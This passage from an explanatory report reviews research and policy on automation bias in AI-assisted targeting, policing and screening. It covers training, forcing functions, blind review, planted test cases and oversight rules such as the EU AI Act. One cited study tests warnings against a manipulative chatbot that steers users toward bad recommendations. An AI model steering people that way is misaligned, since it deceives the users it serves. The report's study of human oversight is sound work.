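| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

The lesson cut commission errors from 64% of opportunities to 43%, or by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but had no detectable effect on omission errors. Ordering people to check did not reliably reduce either type of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction or having a second student help monitor the screen. Armed forces and police often rely on orders to verify and on a second person to help monitor.

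Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training didn't eliminate the bias, since the students who had the lesson still obeyed more than two wrong instructions in six, but it would be too pessimistic to conclude that training is useless. The lesson took only a few minutes, though Skitka doesn't report whether it made students ignore more of the correct instructions, or whether its effect lasted beyond the session.

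Defense One (2026) quotes Michael Horowitz as saying that the West Point results suggest such training "could be effective" for military personnel. The West Point study of cadets only weakly supports that, because it didn't assign anyone to training.

There is better evidence that general training against bias has lasting effects. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people play an educational computer game or watch a video about several biases, including confirmation bias. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, funded the games to train analysts. Immediately afterwards, the games reduced bias on the researchers' tests by about 32% or more, and the videos by about 19% or more. At least two months later, the reductions were still about 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. The games explained each bias and gave players feedback on their own mistakes,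 which may be why they worked better at first.

People might do well on such tests only because the tests remind them of the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge checked this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They had 290 graduate students play the game and solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The timetable determined whether a student played before or after the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. Students who played first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the case's initial hypothesis.

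This is the best evidence that debiasing training transfers to a new decision, though it comes from a classroom exercise without real consequences. The hypothesis in the case was wrong by design, so the experiment can't show whether trained people also abandon correct hypotheses. Neither study involved advice from a machine. An analyst who has learned to look for contrary evidence might more carefully question a label she likes, but nobody appears to have tested that with targeting or surveillance software.

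### Accountability for accuracy

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look for evidence before making it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told groups of students in the flight simulator that they would have to justify different parts of their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those accountable for other things, such as response speed, did not improve in the same way. Holding an officer accountable for producing too few targets gives him no reason to check a second photograph.

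Mosier, Skitka and colleagues did not find the same effect in professionals. When they tried to make airline pilots accountable in a 1998 simulator study, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or conscientious pilots may tend both to feel accountable and to check. Students may have had more room to improve because pilots already expect to be held responsible for a crash.

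The test closest to security work is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable. The summary doesn't distinguish errors made by following wrong advice from errors made by rejecting right advice.

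That separation matters because accountability can push people towards whichever mistake nobody will blame them for. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) concludes that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn of it before they decide, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they decided. A targeting officer usually knows what the commander wants. The officer may reject sound targets if an inquiry follows only when a strike kills civilians, or approve unsound ones if the commander asks questions only when the target list is short.

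### Judging first and other forced pauses

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think at the moment of decision. They include requiring users to answer before they see the system's advice, delaying that advice, and asking users to rule out an alternative. The idea came partly from medicine, where a doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

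In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. The participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Those in the three forcing designs had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, 64% of people who saw the suggestion at once chose the ingredient it suggested, compared with 48% of those in the forcing designs.

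But overall accuracy barely changed. The table gives the share of people who picked the right ingredient. The first row isn't in the published results but follows from the other two, since the AI was right on 75% of questions.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
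| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing raised the share of correct decisions by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. If those rates held for other systems, and following a wrong AI were as bad as rejecting a right one, forcing would improve decisions overall only where the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With a system that was right 99% of the time, as the Metropolitan Police's face alerts were in January, forcing would lead to nearly five fewer correct decisions in every 100. The five-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance, and people might behave differently with a better system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive influence on appropriate reliance, but on these figures its benefit depends heavily on the AI's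 accuracy.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect among experts. They asked veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first seems to make people defer to the AI less partly because it makes them more attached to their own answer. That may be one reason why people in the aircraft experiments, who all answered first, so often refused useful corrections.

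Requiring people to write a response to a warning doesn't necessarily make the warning more effective. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people using a manipulative chatbot. Without a warning, people followed its steered recommendations 72% of the time. A well-timed warning that needed no reply cut this to 54%. When people had to write a response to the same warning, the rate was 63%, which was not significantly different from either figure. With about 30 people in each group, the trial can't show that the writing did harm, but it gives no sign that it helped. Because the steered recommendations were all bad, the trial also can't show whether the warning would put people off good advice.

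*AI Watchdog* cites another recent study, by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), in which cognitive forcing also failed to correct a biased AI's influence, this time on decisions about mental-health emergencies. Such decisions are much closer to police work than choosing ingredients is.

The time a wait adds depends on the job. A 30-second wait for each of the Metropolitan Police's 200 alerts in January would have totalled 100 minutes. For a list of 1,000 targets, it would take more than eight hours. Even a short wait can be too long, because a wanted man walking at a normal pace covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds, and an air-defence crew may not have 30 seconds.

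Forcing designs also annoy people. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants tended to like and trust least the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong. The designs most helped people who enjoy mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and lower performance. Staff who dislike a pause will look for a way around it, such as typing the same word into every box.

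A more selective approach would interrupt people only when there is something to reconsider. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which prompt users to think about their decisions, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt a particular recommendation. In a targeting system, a defeater might be a notice that nobody had confirmed a building's use for seven years. The proposal is philosophical and has not been tested in a trial, but such a notice would at least give operators evidence, unlike an instruction to verify.

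### Showing confidence or likelihood

Showing a confidence level with each alert can help people decide which ones to check. In the earlier example of a million people screened, the software raised 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose it could sort them into "probable" and "possible", and put 80% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones into the first group. About 44% of the probable alerts would then be right, compared with about 2% of the possible ones. An officer with time for 200 careful checks could start with the probable group and check all of its roughly 180 alerts.

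Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the effect of telling people how reliable their aid is in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Their 24 participants decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, using an aid that detected friendly transponders. When the aid got no reply it reported "unknown", which could mean an enemy or, as with the Tornado, a friend with broken equipment. The researchers told half the participants how reliable the aid was, and that half adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than the others as its reliability changed. This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on a shooting decision, though only in a small laboratory study.

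Showing people how an aid's confidence changes from case to case can help them recover from a mistake. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had pilots deal with ice on a simulated aircraft, using an aid that was sometimes wrong. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence as it changed stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

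The evidence for showing confidence scores is weaker. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that the scores helped people trust an AI more when it was more likely to be right, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that the people and the AI struggled with the same cases. If a picture is so dark that the software is unsure, a human reviewer may do no better. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, a comparison group that also saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain did no better than the group that saw only explanations.

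All this assumes that the score is accurate. An officer who followed the scores of the US Air Force's overconfident missile-recognition program would have done worse than one who ignored them. Systems tend to become overconfident when the terrain or the camera angle changes, which is also when operators most need a warning. A display should base its score on recent results under similar conditions, and show no score when there aren't any. It should also give the chance that the alert is right rather than a similarity score.

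### When explanations help and when they mislead

Explanations can make an AI's wrong advice more convincing, even though they are meant to help people see where its reasoning fails. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. Consistent with this, people in their study who saw explanations immediately did far worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

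Explanations are better at reducing overreliance on AI when they make an answer quick to check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than partial ones, which left people to work out the rest. Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a similar result with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that explanations help when they make checking easier, because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

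A risk score is harder to check than a path through a maze, where everything needed to verify the answer is on the page. An analyst who knows that software rated a man as dangerous because of his phone contacts still doesn't know whether he is dangerous, or even whether the phone is his. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested two ways of showing people a language model's written analysis while they predicted incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Neither significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

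Explanations slightly raised the Dutch police officers' trust in advice that went against their experience, but the cases had no known right answers, so nobody can tell whether that was an improvement. The explanations most likely to help an analyst are the simplest, such as the original image, its date, and a list of the sources behind a score. With these, she can check the evidence about a building instead of the system's argument about it, and she can see when two findings that look separate come from the same report. Reading this material takes time, but usually less than finding it herself.

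### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have their own remedy for confirmation bias. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, described Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst using it works through eight steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis, preferably with colleagues.
2. List the evidence for and against them, including things one would expect to see but hasn't.
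3. Draw a table and compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis before going on to the next piece.
4. Remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well, and reconsider the hypotheses.
5. Look for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, instead of the one with the most in its favour.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask whether they could be wrong or deceptive.
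7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are.
8. List future events that would change the conclusion.

Suppose an analyst has a picture of a large vehicle at the edge of a wood.

| Evidence | Missile launcher | Timber lorry | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long covered load | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Software labels it a launcher | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Guards stand nearby | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
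| Tracks lead to a sawmill | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |
| The engine is warm | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Items that conflict | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The table is useful because it makes the analyst consider the timber lorry and the decoy at all, and because it shows that the covered load, which may have caught her eye first, doesn't help her choose between the explanations. But the count at the bottom favours the launcher, and that may be badly wrong.

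If we ignore the decoy hypothesis and assume the district has 99 timber lorries for every launcher, the odds of a launcher start at 1 to 99. The software's label multiplies them by nine, as in the earlier example, and the guards multiply them by three. Tracks to a sawmill are ten times as likely for a timber lorry, so they divide the odds by ten. The final odds are 2.7 to 99, or a chance of under 3%. The table gave each conflict the same weight and left out how rare launchers are. Heuer warned analysts not to let the table make the decision for them, but the table provides no way to combine the evidence correctly.

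Tests with real analysts found little benefit. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not. Those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and they concluded that ACH may make judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts who used it were also less likely to take account of base rates, which the ACH table leaves out.

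*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with others from the same cohort who hadn't. The untrained group gave more coherent probabilities and was, if anything, slightly more accurate. After the analysts had finished, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged the answers of several analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. This method requires no extra training, but it needs several people working independently on the same question, and it won't remove an error they all share, such as trust in the same wrong label.

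*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) also found no evidence that ACH improves probability judgements. People using it gave weight to evidence that didn't really distinguish between the hypotheses, the mistake step four is meant to prevent.

The layout of an Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) table may affect confirmation bias. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found that students showed less of this bias when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of the usual layout. The usual layout did no better than ordinary text. In the second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias on the task, which left little for a different layout to reduce. This doesn't mean that analysts in general are free of the bias, since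 the naval and army analysts in the older experiments did favour evidence for their first view.

ACH has been better tested with intelligence analysts than any other method here, and the results don't support using it to make judgements more accurate. It also takes far longer than the minute or so that a busy targeting team may have for each decision. It might still be useful for things these experiments didn't measure, such as letting a supervisor see which possibilities an analyst considered.

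### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on following wrong advice | Effect on rejecting right advice | Closest test to security work | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with failures | First omission errors fell from 80% to 18%; commission errors did not change | Not reported | Students running a simulated spacecraft | Moderate, for the kind of failure practised |
| Lesson on automation bias | Commission errors fell from 64% to 43%; omission errors did not change | Not reported | Students in a flight simulator | Weak to moderate |
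| General debiasing training | Not tested with machine advice | Not tested | Graduate students solving a business case | Moderate for confirmation bias, none for AI |
| Accountability for accuracy | Fell among students but not among pilots | Unclear | Students in simulated combat | Mixed |
| Judging first or waiting | Fell from 64% to 48% | Probably rises | Aircraft identification, without a comparison group | Moderate for less deference, weak for better decisions |
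| Confidence or reliability displays | Reliance followed reliability more closely | Can improve too, if the figures are accurate | 24 people in simulated combat | Moderate |
| Explanations | Falls if they make checking easy, and can rise if they don't | Varies | Police officers and predictions of reoffending | Mixed |
| ACH | Not tested with machine advice | Not tested | Working intelligence analysts | Fairly strong evidence of little or no benefit |

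## What organisations and laws can do about bias

Even a well-trained analyst can't check a target properly in 72 seconds. Her organisation decides how many cases she gets, how old the records she uses can be, and whether she hears a colleague's verdict before giving her own.

### Limits on each reviewer's caseload

Laws already limit workloads in some civilian safety jobs. In 1987, American newspapers reported that overworked laboratory technicians were missing cancers in cervical smears, and Congress tightened the law the next year. A technician may now read at most 100 slides by eye in a day, over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes for each. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images.

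The limit on how many targets a staff can review each day depends on how long a proper check takes. If each check takes half an hour, ten reviewers working six hours a day can check 120 targets a day. Checking 1,000 a day would require 84 reviewers. The limit has an effect only if unchecked targets stay off the strike list.

Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, cites research in which people with very little time closely followed an algorithm's suggestions. Other experiments on time pressure gave mixed results, but there is still a case for limiting it, because even a sceptical analyst needs time to open a second source.

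### Second reviewers who know the first answer

A second opinion is worth much less if the person giving it has already heard the first. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI ran a fingerprint from the scene through its computer, which returned a list of similar prints. An examiner concluded that the fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose print was on the list. Two FBI colleagues, who knew the examiner's conclusion when they checked it, agreed. An expert appointed by the court also agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police identified another man.

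Checking works much better when it is blind, meaning the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Five examiners declared a false match, but no two of them made the same mistake, so a blind second check would have caught all the false matches. It would also have caught most of the true matches that examiners missed.

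Besides deferring to machines, people may try less hard when they know that someone else is checking. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some of them saw marks left by a robot that had supposedly inspected the boards already. Of five defects that the robot missed, this group found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2. The group with the robot searched just as much of each picture, so they seem to have looked without paying full attention.

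The table uses the earlier example of software that screens a million people and raises 99 true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Each reviewer passes 95% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | True alerts passed | False alerts passed | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 94 | 200 | 32% |
| Second reviewer copies the first | 94 | 200 | 32% |
| Two blind reviewers, both must approve | 89 | 40 | 69% |
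| Two blind reviewers, a third settles disagreements blind | 98 | 104 | 49% |

Requiring two approvals removes the most false alerts but loses about five more true ones than a single reviewer. Calling in a third person loses almost none, so it may suit a search for dangerous people better than a decision to fire a weapon. Barot considers a similar arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately and a third party settles disagreements, ideally without knowing who made which decision.

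The table assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which overstates the benefit of a second reviewer when both look at the same picture. Suppose half the false alerts are close lookalikes and each reviewer passes 80% of those. Two blind reviewers would then both pass 340 false alerts, compared with 500 for one reviewer.

### Separate teams and expiry dates

The people who nominate a target have usually spent days building the case for it, and their commander may judge them by how many targets they produce. A separate team can start by asking what would make the target unlawful or wrong. That team needs access to the original sources, a manager who isn't judged by the length of the target list, and the power to hold a target back.

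The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm called for red teams, which argue against the prevailing view, to counter biases such as confirmation bias in targeting. Civilian-harm specialists could do this work, but commanders were free to leave them out of the planning, as they did before the Minab strike. Making the specialists' review compulsory would have removed that choice, but it would still have been a weak safeguard because Central Command had only one specialist left.

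Expiry dates help prevent errors from old records. In the earlier example, 2% of the entries in a target database became wrong each year, and about 10% were wrong after five years without checks. If each entry expired after a year unless someone confirmed it, about 1% would be wrong at any time. Checking 20,000 entries a year for half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, which is the work of about six full-time analysts.

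An expired entry has to drop out of the list automatically, because a busy analyst can click past a warning. Renewal should also require new evidence, such as the date of a recent photograph, because otherwise an analyst might simply confirm the old label.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

A high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping a system's recommendations, though critics often treat figures such as VioGén's as proof. Spanish police kept that system's risk rating about 95% of the time. If software makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right, three very different reviewers could approve almost the same number.

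| Reviewer | Recommendations approved | Wrong ones approved, out of 50 | Right ones rejected, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the right ones | 951 | 20 | 19 |
| Approves 95% at random | 950 | about 48 | about 48 |

An approval rate is informative only when compared with the software's accuracy. If reviewers approve 99% of recommendations from a system that is right 80% of the time, they must be approving many errors.

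Courts may look at approval rates for a different reason, to find out who really makes a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA counted as an automated decision, although bank employees formally decided on each loan. By Barot's account, the employees never contested the score, so their involvement wasn't meaningful. The approval rate is a sensible test for that purpose, but it can't show how many of the scores were wrong.

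Auditors can use logs of review times and opened files to find approvals that officers didn't check. If an officer approved a target in four seconds and never opened the photograph, he didn't check it. But a long review time doesn't prove that he did, since he may have left the file open while doing something else. To learn how good the approvals were, an auditor has to draw a random sample of them and investigate those cases afresh.

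Organisations should also avoid demanding a written reason only from people who override the software, because that makes approval the easy choice. Barot notes that people have another incentive to agree if the algorithm will be blamed for a shared mistake but they will be blamed for departing from its recommendation.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's accuracy is to mix cases with known answers into the real ones, as airports do with X-ray screeners. A police force could plant false face matches among its alerts, and a targeting staff could plant records of buildings that have changed use.

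Suppose reviewers catch all 60 planted errors. They might still miss some real ones, because a perfect score can be partly luck. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all 60 is:

(1 − *m*)^60

The chance of catching all 60 planted errors falls to 5% when the miss rate, *m*, is about 4.9%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so auditors can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. After a perfect score, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives roughly the same limit. For a limit of 1%, reviewers would have to catch about 300 in a row. If they missed three of the 60, the upper limit would be about 12%.

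Whether a 5% miss rate is good enough depends on the number of real errors. At that rate, an average of 0.5 out of ten false alerts would get through, compared with 50 out of the 1,000 in the screening example.

The planted errors must resemble the ones the machine really makes. Reviewers who catch 60 false matches with blurred images of strangers might still miss lookalikes. Planting too many errors also makes the test less realistic, because people spot errors more easily when they are common. Planting 60 among the Metropolitan Police's alerts in January would have raised the share of false alerts from 1% to nearly a quarter, and officers would probably have become more suspicious than usual. Planting two a month would be more realistic, but the test would take two and a half years. Thirty similar forces could finish it in a month by pooling their results, though they would learn only how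 well they did on average.

Auditors also need to plant correct alerts, or officers could pass the test by rejecting every alert. The system must withdraw a planted case before anyone can act on it, or a planted gun alert could send armed police to a school, as the cancelled alert did in Baltimore County.

Planting test cases is even more useful for detecting omission errors. American cervical screening laboratories have to re-examine at least 10% of the slides they judged normal, but random rechecks work poorly when threats are very rare. In the screening example, one of the nearly 999,000 people the software didn't flag was a threat. Rechecking 10% of them would give only a 10% chance of finding that person. Sending 60 volunteers from the watchlist past the cameras would reveal far more.

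### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including facial recognition in public places and some police risk scores. Developers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to understand their limits, override their output, stop them and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the machine.

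Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to make the people overseeing a system aware of automation bias. This is a modest aim, since a lesson on the bias did not reduce omission errors in the flight simulator study. The article sets no caseload limit and doesn't require planted test cases, but its requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could justify both.

The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An agency might argue that it had complied even if the second person saw the first one's answer, but it would lose much of the benefit. The rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.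 In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

These rules don't apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The new date for high-risk uses such as policing is 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, and AI components of the EU's large border and security databases have until the end of that year, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A police force that installs a system before December 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before Article 14 applies, unless the system's design changes significantly.

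Armed forces don't have to comply with the Act, which excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Because of the word "exclusively", software that an intelligence service shares with the police may still fall under the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, which leaves the law uncertain. For example, a tool that watches a railway station for terrorists could plausibly serve both.

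### American rules on weapons and targeting

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons, although Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary can waive most of that review if there is an urgent military need.

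The directive doesn't cover decision-support systems such as Maven, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to close this gap. They propose making one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement, reviewing AI-generated targets carefully at every stage, keeping logs that auditors can read, and giving decision-support systems the same legal reviews as weapons. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets at three stages would take 500 hours. Without more staff or fewer targets, reviewers would probably sign off on some targets without checking them.

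CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring the software that chooses targets under the same policy as the missile. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tighter definitions, because people already use terms such as "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" interchangeably for quite different systems.

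The Pentagon had a chance to settle this in 2026, when a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, who feared the department would move too fast to think about the consequences. On 16 September, about two weeks after the deadline, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reports.

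The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which would shift the human role from approving each shot towards vetoing it. It warns commanders against over-reliance on AI output but leaves detailed ethical guidance for later. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

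The doctrine also suggests that AI could corroborate target data by comparing reports from several platforms. This would work only if the platforms had independent sources, since otherwise the software would count the same report twice.

### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support. It calls for training for anyone who uses military AI or approves its use, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias", as Kahn and colleagues note. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but it isn't legally binding and sets no test of whether the training has worked.

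United Nations talks in Geneva concern only lethal autonomous weapons. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, a group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Their December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The definition excludes software that recommends targets to an officer.

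The December draft called for states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". For a weapon that can attack without a person approving each target, this would mainly apply to the people who decide to launch it and those who supervise it. The draft also called for limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and number of attacks. Those limits would reduce harm even if everyone involved trusted the weapon too much.

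The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes stricter limits in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, but a tank is still a military object. The restriction would therefore prevent many of the wrong strikes that result from old information. It would not have applied at Minab, where people approved the targets.

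The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a planning meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The December wording on automation bias may therefore not match the final text. Russia welcomed the report but said that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control.

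At the review conference in November, countries compromised by agreeing to spend two years developing an instrument and to make recommendations on whether it should be binding, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, and the convention works by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most AI-assisted targeting unless states widened the definition.

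### Whether human-oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 such policies and found that they depend on people to oversee algorithms, which experiments suggest people do badly. The promise of human oversight reassures the public and makes a flawed system easier to adopt. When the system fails, officials can blame the person overseeing it and avoid questions about why they bought it.

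Barot describes evidence that supports the first part of this argument. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), clinicians chose treatments no better with an AI's recommendations than without them, and did worse than the AI alone either way. In an experiment by Green and a colleague, people who saw a risk score for a criminal defendant predicted reoffending less accurately than the score did. They also couldn't judge how well they or the algorithm were doing.

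But people don't always fail at oversight. The reviewers in Baltimore County recognised a crisp packet within two minutes, and the fingerprint examiners would have caught one another's false matches if they had worked blind. Green's point is stronger as a claim that most oversight rules don't distinguish good checking from bad. Both the careful reviewer in the screening example and the one who barely improved on the machine would satisfy a rule that only requires a human decision.

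Another reply is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as slowing a process down, explaining a decision and being answerable for it. They argue that lawmakers should say which role they want a person to play and provide the conditions for it. Holding a person answerable can be unfair if they never had a real chance to intervene. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The Patriot director whom an army board wanted to reprimand may be an example.

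Green doesn't propose removing the reviewers, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it as promised. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it. Tests with planted errors could supply much of the evidence. Public approval is harder to arrange for a secret targeting system because an enemy could exploit a published list of its weaknesses. A legislative committee or an inspector with security clearance could examine the results instead, though neither would give the public the same say.

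The argument that oversight rules legitimise bad systems also depends on what an agency would have done without the rules. Suppose a city uses the screening software with the weaker reviewer, so that police stop 800 harmless people. If the city would have bought the software anyway, the reviewer has spared 200 others from being stopped. But if councillors approved the purchase only because someone promised a human check, the promise led to all 800 mistaken stops and to the discovery of 94 threats. Green makes a plausible case that such promises influence decisions, but nobody has measured how often an agency would have decided differently without them.
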